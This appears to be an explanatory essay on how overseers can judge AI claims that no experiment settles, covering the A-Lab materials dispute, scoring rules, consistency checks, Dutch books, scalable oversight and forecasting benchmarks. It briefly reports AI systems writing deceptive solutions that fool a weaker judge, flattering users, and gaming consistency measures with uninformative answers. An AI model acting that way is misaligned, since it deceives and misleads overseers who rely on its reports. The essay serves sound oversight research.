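# Overseeing AI claims that no experiment can settle

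## What an experiment settles and which claims it cannot reach

Overseeing an AI system means deciding which of its outputs to believe, reward or act on. For many outputs, a test can inform that decision. An overseer can run a program to see whether it crashes, or put a load on a new alloy to see whether it cracks. Other outputs can't be tested, or the result arrives only after the decision has been made. Examples include forecasts of the economy ten years from now, assessments of a tax reform, advice on a thirty-year strategy, and theories about scales that no instrument can probe. AI systems can produce all of these on request, and researchers disagree about what an overseer should rely on to judge them.

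### A test that settled most of a dispute

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Software picks compounds that calculations predict to be stable and proposes recipes, robot arms mix and bake the powders, and a diffractometer fires X-rays at the product. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so the pattern of peaks serves as a rough fingerprint of the compound. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

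Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected on social media soon afterwards and then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton for a full re-analysis (Chemistry World, 2024), published as Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They digitised the diffraction patterns from the original paper's supplement and refitted them with the same software the A-Lab had used. All but one of the syntheses that the original paper classed as clear successes had at least one serious error. Half of the fits were too poor to be meaningful. In two thirds of the cases, the predicted compound was an ordered version of a known disordered one. The prediction gave each metal its own fixed positions, but the metals in the known compound are scattered at random. Three compounds were already in the standard crystal database.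 Leeman and colleagues concluded that the laboratory had found no new materials.

One of the compounds, Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub>, is an example. If magnesium and nickel kept to separate positions, the pattern would have an extra peak near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has none there. The product is more likely an ordinary mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides, which chemists have studied for years.

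The A-Lab group then refitted its diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. *Nature* published the correction in January 2026, according to Dairaghi in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. *Author Correction*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, confirms 36 of 40 reported successes and calls the other four inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone. The group dropped one further compound because it had been accidentally included in the training data. They add that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

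An arbiter here is a test or observation whose result both sides of a dispute would accept as settling it. Diffraction came close to being one. The patterns were public, so the critics could work from the same measurements. Both camps accepted the same method, Rietveld refinement, in which the analyst adjusts a model crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, had said early on that a human could do a better refinement than his software. The result could also go against either side. The A-Lab group lost four compounds in its own refit, and a peak at 21 degrees would have counted against the critics.

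Novelty, by contrast, depended on a definition. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as a success if it yields the target in ordered or partly disordered form. Leeman and colleagues hold that if a predicted compound differs from a known one only in its ordering, someone has to demonstrate that ordering. Many of the compounds can therefore be "confirmed" by the paper's criterion and "not new" by Leeman's, and further diffraction runs would not change that.

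The arbiter also had limits of its own. Different structures can give the same powder pattern, and where two metals scatter X-rays almost equally, as tin and antimony do, ordering barely shows. A chemist in that position can at least turn to another instrument. Then there is the time it all took, a little over two years from paper to correction for 17 days of robot work. By 2026 the laboratory was iterating at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

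### Five ways to be without an arbiter

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called a question trans-scientific if it is a question of fact that people can state in the language of science but science cannot answer. His examples came mostly from radiation and reactor safety. They fit AI outputs fairly well, though his three categories need to be split into five.

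Sometimes the outcome comes too late to inform a decision. A forecasting question about 2050 will have a resolution (the term for both the answer and the moment it becomes known), but nobody deciding this year can use it.

Sometimes only half of the comparison happens. When a government cuts a tax, it cannot observe how the following year would have gone without the cut.

Some events happen only once and have many causes that are hard to separate. Weinberg's example is the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy had to estimate what one man, Khrushchev, would do. Weinberg argued that physics can predict the path of a particular object, whereas the social sciences can at best predict the average behaviour of large groups. Such questions are easy to misjudge because they do get an answer. Khrushchev backed down, but we learn very little from that about whether an adviser who had put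 the chance at 60% understood him better than one who had said 90%.

The experiment needed to test a claim may be too large or too long to run. Weinberg calculated that it would take about eight billion mice to establish, at 95% confidence, whether 150 millirems of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. At 60% confidence, it would take 195 million. Directly checking an estimate that a catastrophic reactor accident has a chance of one in ten million per reactor per year would mean running roughly a thousand reactors for ten thousand years.

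People may also disagree about what a good answer is. Weinberg included the choice between branches of science in this category because it concerns what is valuable, not what is true. The dispute over "new" materials was a mild case of this kind of disagreement.

*Science and Trans-Science*, a letter to the journal that had published Weinberg's article of the same name, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The objection is fair and applies to the five reasons above. A cheaper experiment or a bigger telescope can make a claim testable when the obstacle is cost or distance. But we can never observe how the year would have gone without the tax cut, although a randomized trial, where one is possible, can estimate a policy's average effect.

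The table places the four kinds of claim that matter most here, each with an invented example.

| Domain | Example of a claim | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Economic forecasting | "There is a 30% chance of a recession in Germany in 2031." | The answer comes late, and the year happens once |
| Policy analysis | "The housing subsidy raised rents by 4%." | Nobody observes rents without the subsidy |
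| Long-horizon strategy | "Building a chip industry now will leave the country safer in 2060." | Lateness, no view of the alternative, a single run of history, and disagreement about "safer" |
| Theoretical science | "Space comes in discrete units about 10<sup>-35</sup> metres across." | No foreseeable instrument reaches that scale |

Strategy claims are the hardest to test. Economic forecasts are the easiest, since an overseer can replace a question about 2031 with a hundred questions about next quarter and check the answers against what happens. But success on the short-term questions may not be good evidence of accuracy on the long-term one.

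Most real documents contain both claims that can be settled by checking and claims that cannot. In a policy report, the quotations, sums and citations can all be checked. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a report by the consultancy Deloitte, published by the Australian government, that contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. The fabrication came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media. Nothing in the report revealed it, so somebody had to look up the judgment. Li and colleagues state the general point as a proposition: if two cases leave the same record but differ in the fact at issue, a checker who reads only the record cannot be right about both. Weinberg advised answering every part of a question that science can answer before arguing over the rest. For AI-written analysis, those parts seem the obvious place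 to start, though the remaining claims have no equivalent source to check them against.

When no experiment can settle a claim, a field also loses a way to correct its mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) treat this episode as typical in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They say that scientists' judgement is often bad, but fields progress anyway because later work exposes the mistakes. This correction works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

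Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute define "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" as tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Spotting a bus in a photograph is also fuzzy, because nobody can write down the rule for it, but it isn't hard to supervise, because people get it right.

### Why mathematics is different

No experiment bears on a theorem, but a theorem differs from an untestable theory because a machine can check its proof. When the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program checks each small step against fixed rules and accepts or rejects the whole. It makes no difference how long the proof is or whether its source is honest. Bowkis and colleagues accordingly put proving a mathematical result at the "crisp" end of their scale, among tasks where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree.

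The check works largely because the proof is written in a formal language. Proofs in ordinary prose can still fool a reader, and Bowkis and colleagues cite compelling but false ones among the known errors of current models. The check also covers only the statement as entered. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement means what it should, and whether the theorem was worth proving remains a matter of taste. Even so, the check reduces the part that needs human judgement from perhaps thousands of lines to a few, and nobody has achieved a similar reduction for a claim about rents.

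### Scoring forecasts that resolve

Forecasts are harder to check than a theorem but easier to check than a thirty-year strategy. Several hundred outcomes can show a good deal about a forecaster's reliability, although a single outcome cannot show that a probability of 70% was wrong.

Calibration is how closely a source's stated probabilities match the frequency of the events. For example, about 70% of the events it puts at 70% should happen. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose a system gives 90% to a fall in inflation, 70% to a cut in interest rates, 70% to a rise in unemployment and 20% to a bank failure. Inflation falls and the central bank cuts rates, but unemployment does not change and no bank fails. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.09,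 0.49 and 0.04, and the unemployment forecast accounts for more than three quarters of their total. Their mean, the Brier score, is about 0.16. Perfect foresight would score 0, and answering 50% to everything would score 0.25.

The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ and states $q$. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

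The first term on the right does not depend on what the forecaster says. The second is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so the forecaster gets the lowest expected score by stating their actual belief. If they believe the probability is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 90% or 50% gives 0.25.

If the score is instead the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring, the expected score becomes $0.7(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$, which falls until $q$ reaches 1. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% therefore does best by forecasting 100%.

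Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a scoring rule as proper if forecasters can never improve their expected score by stating something other than their true belief, and strictly proper if any other statement has a worse expected score. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalizes a confident miss far more harshly than the Brier score does. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) lists the forecasting site Good Judgment Open as using the Brier score and its rival Metaculus as using the logarithmic score.

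A scoring scheme can easily remove the incentive to give honest probabilities by accident. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, draws on years of football prediction tournaments in the mathematics department at York. If the winner takes the whole prize, a player in second place with a few matches left should stop giving honest probabilities and gamble on extreme ones. A bonus for beating some threshold distorts the incentive in a similar way. A developer who rewards only the AI forecaster at the top of a leaderboard sets up much the same contest.

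A Brier score also means little unless we know which questions it covers. A forecaster who predicts a 10% chance of rain every morning will average 0.09 in a place where it rains one day in ten. One who predicts 50% every morning will average 0.25 in a place where it rains every other day. Both are perfectly calibrated, though neither can tell a wet day from a dry one. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

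However, the formula requires an outcome of 0 or 1 for each question, and most of the claims in the table will not have one in time.

### Supervising systems that know more than their supervisors

AI safety researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. The term covers methods for supervising AI on tasks whose results people cannot judge well unaided, though its meaning has shifted a little. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Dario Amodei and co-authors focused in 2016 on making good use of scarce human attention when training AI models. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) is concerned with supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the method must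 stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

Bowman and colleagues also ran an experiment using a design called sandwiching. Non-experts work with a model that knows more than they do but is unreliable, and experts check the results only at the end. The participants talked with a chat assistant to answer two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

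That is encouraging, but it relied on an answer key in place of the experts, and nobody has an answer key for a claim about 2060. Such methods have also seen little use outside research. *Comprehension Audits*, published in October 2026, found no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

There are roughly six views on what to rely on when nobody knows the answers. Some researchers look for coherence, because if a set of answers can't all be true, at least one is wrong, whatever the truth is. Others go by track record, and give a system's open forecasts some of the trust it earned on questions that have resolved. A more traditional approach is to give weight to agreement among human experts. Supporters of peer prediction would score each answer by its statistical relation to the answers of other people or models. Those who favour debate and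 similar methods want the overseer to judge a structured argument step by step instead of judging the conclusion. Some doubt that any of these checks is good enough for the largest claims, and would limit how far anyone acts on those claims.

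## Checking whether a system's answers fit together

Nobody can check this year whether the forecast of a 30% chance of a German recession in 2031 is right, but an overseer can open a fresh session and ask the system for the chance that Germany avoids one that year. If the system answers 55%, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, because one or the other outcome has to happen and their probabilities should add up to 100%. The overseer still doesn't know which number is wrong, but finding the error took a minute and no knowledge of economics.

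A coherence check tests whether several answers can all be true together. It doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so an overseer who knows far less than the system can still run it, and can check answers about 2060 as easily as answers about next week. A failed check proves that at least one answer is wrong, whereas track records and expert opinions can mislead.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. The overseer looks for a relation $P$ between questions that guarantees some relation $Q$ between their true answers, and then tests whether the model's answers satisfy $Q$ as well:

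$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots).$$

Here the $x$'s are questions and $f(x)$ is the model's answer to $x$. In the recession example, $P$ is "the second question is the negation of the first" and $Q$ is "the two probabilities add up to 1". Other rules come from common knowledge. For example, a forecast of the men's 100-metre world record can't be slower for 2036 than for 2032, because a record never gets worse.

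### Catching a superhuman chess engine

Chess was a good test case for this because engines already play far better than their overseers. No human can say whether an engine has rated a difficult position correctly. But a beginner can see that if a position has no pawns or castling, turning the board a quarter turn doesn't change the game, so the engine's rating should stay the same.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They generated 200,000 positions without pawns and rotated or mirrored each one. The rating changed by more than 0.05 in about a fifth of the positions and by more than 0.5 in roughly 180 of them. Rotating or mirroring the board changed the player's winning chances by up to 69 percentage points. In a position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning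 and recommended a rook move. After Black made that move, the engine put the chance at 0%.

Letting the engine search eight times as many positions before answering cut the number of failures only by a factor of three to seven. Fluri and colleagues also found up to nine times as many serious failures when they used a genetic algorithm to search for positions that maximised the disagreement, instead of sampling positions at random. Finding no failures on randomly chosen questions is therefore fairly weak evidence that a system's answers fit together.

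The engine still wins its games. An incoherent answer proves that there is an error somewhere, but not that the system's advice is worse than the alternatives.

### Betting against a forecaster

With probabilities, we also need to know how bad a contradiction is. A forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 51% to its negation has technically contradicted itself, but hardly anyone would mind. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti supplied a measure in 1937. In it, each stated probability is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and a bettor can buy or sell tickets at those prices. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes the forecaster lose money whatever happens.

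According to de Finetti's theorem, as stated in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a finite set of stated probabilities allows no Dutch book (a set of bets that wins in every outcome) if and only if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes produces all of them. If the probabilities all come from one distribution, every bet priced at them has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no combination of bets can win in every outcome. The converse is more useful to an overseer. If no distribution fits the probabilities, a Dutch book exists, and a computer can find it by linear programming. If the search finds none, the answers have passed every test that the laws of probability could impose on them.

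In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, for example, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models about a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. One set of answers gave a probability of 0.4000 for a small fall (between −1 and 0), 0.3833 for a small rise (between 0 and 1), and 0.8167 for a small move in either direction (between −1 and 1). A small move is either a small fall or a small rise, so its probability should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833.

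The bettor buys a third of a ticket on the small fall and a third on the small rise, and sells a third of a ticket on the small move. If the stock makes a small move, the bettor collects a third on one of the purchased tickets and pays out a third on the sold one. If it doesn't, no ticket pays. The payouts cancel in both cases, so the bettor keeps the difference in price:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.8167 - 0.4000 - 0.3833) = 0.01113.$$

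The stakes add up to 1, so this is a sure profit of 0.01113 per unit staked. The same number measures how far the answers are from being consistent. Raising the probabilities of the small fall and the small rise by 0.01113 each and lowering that of the small move by the same amount makes the three consistent, and no set of smaller adjustments would do so.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had earlier built ten such checks for questions about world events. The table gives three of the main ones, where $F$ is the forecaster's stated probability. The failing answers are invented.

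| Check | Rule | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $F(A) + F(\text{not } A) = 1$ | Recession 30%, no recession 55% |
| Conjunction | $F(A \text{ and } B)$ is at most the smaller of $F(A)$ and $F(B)$, and at least $F(A) + F(B) - 1$ | Recession 30%, recession and a change of government 35% |
| Conditional probability | $F(A) \times F(B \text{ given } A) = F(A \text{ and } B)$ | Recession 30%, change of government given a recession 50%, both 25% (should be 15%) |

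Their arbitrage measure is also the profit that a bettor can guarantee, but the bettor trades with an automated dealer whose payouts follow the logarithmic score. Answers of 50% and 60% to a question and its negation score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold between passing and failing. Answers of 89% and 1% score about 0.057, more than five times as high, because ten points change the odds much more near the ends of the scale. Simple subtraction would give both pairs the same score, since each misses 100% by ten points. All ten checks use the arbitrage measure's unit, so an overseer can add up the results.

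### Whether coherent systems forecast better

These checks would be more useful to an overseer if systems that pass them also tended to be accurate. To test this, Paleka and colleagues ran forecasters built on eight language models on questions from prediction platforms and news articles that had resolved in mid-2024. They compared each forecaster's contradictions with its Brier score.

On the platform questions, violations of the conditional-probability rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, so forecasters that broke the rule less tended to be more accurate. This was the only one of the ten checks with a correlation above 0.9, and its correlation on the news questions was 0.71. The negation check had a correlation of only 0.60 on the platform questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that failed it more badly were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

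For all ten checks together, the arbitrage measure had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 with the models' Brier scores. A second measure, which compares the answers with those of a simulated forecaster drawing samples from one model of the world, had higher correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same scores. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the link may exist because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. Judging by the arbitrage totals, I expect an exam to predict Brier scores nearly as well as the consistency checks do.

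Andrews and Sarkar found a closer match between coherence and accuracy in newer models. They asked 15 models fourteen questions about a stock's next-day return, each in its own session, for 100 combinations of stock and date. The sure profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. The accuracy ranking is less reliable than the coherence ranking. Some models' training data extended past the test dates and may have included some outcomes, and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in accuracy, compared with 101 in coherence.

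The coherence score also depends heavily on how the overseer asks. In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar added a remark from the user that had no bearing on the stock. Some remarks raised incoherence about tenfold. The worst were those in which the user admitted ignorance but reported a gut feeling of 70%, or said they felt optimistic. Even mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70% made the answers less coherent. Chance variation doesn't explain the contradictions, since 95% of the answers were identical on all five attempts. The contradictions almost vanished when all fourteen questions appeared in one prompt.

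The simplest check is to ask the same question several times. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), frontier models rarely contradicted themselves this way, although models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often did. Checks of more complex relations between answers still expose errors. Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence when their questions linked two stocks or several days.

Some early evidence suggests that coherence can help a weak overseer check a strong system. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment in which a small model (0.6 billion parameters) examined honest and deceptive solutions written by GPT-5. The deceptive solutions fooled the small model when it judged them directly, but a coherence score favoured the honest ones. The score measures how much more probability the small model assigns to the solutions together than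 separately.

In medicine, though, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) found that more consistent models reproduced more of the clinical mistakes in a set that physicians had validated, even after adjusting for medical exam results. Mancoridis and Hitzig measured consistency by asking each model to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then asking the same model whether its output had that property. They tested only ten models, and within any one model consistency didn't predict which concepts it got wrong.

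Much of the effect came from a single test, in which a model gives an answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorses it. A model that seldom finds fault with its own work will do well on this test. Agreeing with oneself in this way is different from obeying the laws of probability, so the finding doesn't refute the forecasting results. But "consistent" in a model's evaluation results could mean either.

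### Repairing the contradictions

Contradictions may be a sign of error, so Paleka and colleagues tested whether removing them improves forecasts. Their program takes a forecast, generates logically related questions, collects the model's answers to them and replaces the original number with one that fits. With GPT-4o mini, the program made answers more coherent on the rules it used, but it didn't reliably improve coherence on other rules or make the forecasts more accurate.

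Making a system's answers consistent can make some of them less accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Both can't be right, because anyone who wins by five has also won by one. The smallest repair sets both numbers to 45%. This improves both forecasts if the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast less accurate, since 40% was exactly right.

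Yet there is a theorem that seems to promise an improvement every time. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, extending a 2009 result by Predd and colleagues, proves that moving to the nearest coherent set of forecasts lowers the total squared error in every possible outcome. The election example obeys the theorem:

| Result | Total squared error before the repair | After the repair |
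|---|---|---|
| The candidate doesn't win by one point | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| The candidate wins by one to five points | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| The candidate wins by five points or more | 0.610 | 0.605 |

The guaranteed gain is only 0.005, and it applies to the two forecasts added together, so an overseer who cares about only one of them gets no guarantee.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the reasoning behind each forecast is what has been missing. They gave GPT-5.1 web search and had it forecast 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly publishes new questions. It also forecast logically related questions that another model had written. They trained a smaller model on resolved questions to revise the forecasts, using the whole group of forecasts and the reasoning for each. The Brier score fell by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82 to 90%.

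When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning, the Brier score fell by only 2.7%, about as much as with the mechanical repair (2.8%). They also told GPT-5.1 to reconsider the numbers and make them consistent. It made them perfectly consistent, but its Brier score got 4% worse.

Reconciling contradictions seems to account for little of the 9.3% improvement. The improvement was 9.7% without any reward for consistency during training, and 8.9% when ten separate attempts at the same question replaced the related questions. Neither result differs significantly from that of the full method. Consistency didn't reduce accuracy, but most of the gain apparently came from having a model that had practiced on real outcomes take a second look at the evidence.

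Training a model to be accurate seems to improve its consistency more than training it to be consistent improves its accuracy. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 questions generated from news stories. They rewarded accuracy and calibration but not consistency, yet the model's long-range forecasts became much more consistent.

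Those long-range forecasts came from a benchmark by Paleka and colleagues, which has 3,000 checks on about 900 questions that resolve in 2028. Until then, it can measure only coherence. Once the questions resolve, researchers can test whether the models that contradicted themselves least were also the most accurate over several years. The existing correlations all come from questions with much shorter horizons.

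Some researchers want developers to train for consistency directly. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that many faults are invisible in a single answer. A model that flatters its users may sound sensible in every conversation, and the problem shows only when someone compares what it told people with opposite opinions. They also warn that a model can satisfy a consistency measure by giving answers too cautious to contradict anything. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question always passes the negation check.

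Dragonevskiy ran into this problem in practice. Training small models against a simulated bettor cut their negation errors a hundredfold, but half the runs ended in uninformative answers until the training also rewarded calibration. A larger model in the same experiments became almost perfectly coherent while giving near-certain answers to most questions.

### What agreement can prove

Andrews and Sarkar describe an extreme case, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. All of this forecaster's other probabilities follow from that belief. The forecasts are absurd, but they are coherent, so no bettor can construct a Dutch book against them.

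Recommendations can also be consistent without being good. Andrews discusses similar theorems about choices, under which a system's decisions are consistent if they could all serve some single goal. Andrews stresses that this goal could be terrible. In a 2023 experiment that Andrews cites, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between goods. Its choices averaged above 0.997 on a consistency index with a maximum of 1, higher than those of human subjects in comparable experiments. Few people would have considered that score enough reason to trust GPT-3.5 with a government's finances.

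Still, most people feel that a story is more believable when its parts fit together, and philosophers have worked out when that feeling is justified. The standard case, from C. I. Lewis in 1946, involves several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and each witness is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 25%, a second to 50% and a third to 75%. In general, after $n$ independent reports,

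$$\text{odds after the reports} = \text{odds before} \times r^n,$$

where $r$ is how many times likelier a witness is to make the report if the claim is true. If the witnesses are guessing, $r$ is 1, and a thousand matching reports leave the probability at 10%. If the second and third witnesses merely copied the first, their reports add nothing and the probability stays at 25%.

Erik Olsson showed in *Against Coherence* (2005) that agreement raises the probability of a claim only if the reports are at least partly independent and each has some credibility of its own. He also proved, as Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann did separately in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of claims is the more probable, even when the witnesses are independent and partly reliable. Part of the reason is that a detailed story can be more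 coherent than a vague one and still be less likely, because it has more ways to be false.

Agreement among a single AI system's answers is weak evidence that they are true, because they all come from the same training data and the same network. A mistaken belief about housing markets, for example, will probably affect every answer about housing. Such agreement is more like one witness repeating a story than three witnesses telling it. But a contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, even if the answers aren't independent. An overseer can therefore rely far more on a failed check than on a passed one, and needs other evidence that the system is basically credible.

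### Checking a policy memo

Suppose an AI system writes a memo recommending a housing subsidy. It estimates that the subsidy will cost 2 billion euros a year for 400,000 households, that rents will rise by 4% from an average of 12,000 euros a year, and that the typical tenant will be 3,000 euros better off. The subsidy comes to 5,000 euros per household, and the rent increase is 480 euros. That leaves 4,520 euros rather than 3,000, so either a figure is wrong or the memo has left out a large expense.

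Simple slips like this may be rare, because a model writing a memo can see its own earlier sentences. Similarly, GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost vanished in the test where it could see all fourteen questions. A tougher check would be to ask the system about each of the memo's claims in a fresh session. The overseer could ask for the chance that rents rise by more than 2%, and separately for the chance that they rise by more than 6%. The second answer can't be higher than the first. In another session, the overseer could attribute the same proposal to a different political party and see whether the predicted effect on rents changes.

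The recommendation itself is harder to check, but the overseer could adapt the bail experiment by Fluri and colleagues. People disagree about who should get bail, but hardly anyone thinks that an extra crime should help a suspect's case. Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 suspects and made versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail on the original record and approved it on a worse one. For the memo, the overseer could double the programme's cost, leave its benefits unchanged and see whether the system recommends it more strongly.

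A strategy paper allows more checks on conditional probabilities. Suppose a plan for a national chip industry depends on a factory opening by 2035 (60%), on exports by 2045 if it does (50%), and on less exposure to a blockade by 2060 if the exports succeed (70%). The chance of all three is 21%. If the system puts it at 45% in a separate session, that estimate is higher than the plan's steps imply. The overseer can also ask the system to choose between pairs of strategies. If it chooses the chip plan over stockpiling, stockpiling over a new alliance, and the alliance over the chip plan, its choices are circular and can't guide a decision.

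Checking whether answers fit together takes a good deal of preparation. Someone has to turn words like "likely" and "safer" into questions with definite answers, and two people may disagree about whether a rewording keeps the same meaning. Thirty yes-or-no claims can combine in up to about a billion ways, so in practice the overseer has to check small groups. Fluri and colleagues add that some forecasts change what they predict. A published warning about a bank can start a run on it, so different answers before and after publication don't necessarily contradict each other.

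Even a thorough consistency check would miss a wrong assumption that the system applies everywhere. A memo that assumed throughout that landlords would raise rents by 4% would pass if its sums were right, even if landlords would really raise them by 20% and the typical tenant would gain 2,600 euros. It would also pass if it never mentioned that building more homes might work better than a subsidy. The invented court quotation in Deloitte's report would have passed too.

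## Judging a system by its record on questions that resolved

If rents rise by 20% instead of the 4% the housing memo predicted, anyone who kept the memo will be able to see the error in official statistics within a year or two. Supporters of track records want overseers to collect many such results before they trust a system's unresolved forecasts.

Most people already judge weather services by their record. Few of us could check the physics behind a 70% chance of rain, but the service publishes a forecast every day, and by the next evening everyone knows whether it rained. The Brier score comes from weather forecasting, and MacKay credits it to a 1950 article in the *Monthly Weather Review*. An overseer can score a system without following its reasoning or matching its expertise, as long as someone writes down each forecast before the event and the outcome afterward.

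Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, draws a similar lesson from the history of science. Scientists regularly discover new truths, and overseers would like AI systems to do the same. Hubinger attributes this success partly to outcome signals, meaning whether an idea solves a practical problem or correctly predicts an experiment. Hubinger is less impressed by peer review, because researchers in some disciplines have learned to produce interesting results that don't replicate. But Hubinger doesn't think outcomes explain everything, since philosophers make progress without experiments, and gives much of the credit to people who care about a problem and share what they find.

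A related view is that much of what is hard to check now can be checked later. Nobody can judge a strategy memo on the day it arrives, but if it predicts which suppliers will sign up by spring, the overseer will know by summer whether it was right. A developer could have the system attach a few such predictions to every memo and train it on the results. This won't help with questions that experts may still dispute years later, such as whether a research programme rests on a sound idea.

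### How a live benchmark works

A model's training data may include the answers to old questions. ForecastBench, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this by asking only about events whose outcomes aren't yet known (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Software generates the others from public statistics, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, with separate forecasts for up to eight dates between a week and ten years away. AI teams receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline, and the leaderboard updates every night as outcomes come in. The three-year forecasts from July 2024 won't resolve until July 2027, so the current rankings come from shorter-range forecasts.

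When forecasters answer different questions, their scores must be adjusted for difficulty before they can be compared. On market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the Brier score of the market price from the forecaster's own, so a negative result means the forecaster beat the market. Suppose a system gives an event a 90% chance, the market gives it 70%, and the event happens. The system's score is 0.01 and the market's is 0.09, so the adjusted score is −0.08.

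The forecasting site Metaculus compares forecasters with each other on the same questions. Its head-to-head score is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for it}}\right).$$

If the bots gave 60% to the actual outcome and the professionals gave 66%, the bots score about −9.5.

### Where AI forecasters stand

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The best system, from Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce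 a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. On market questions, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before. The institute says the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

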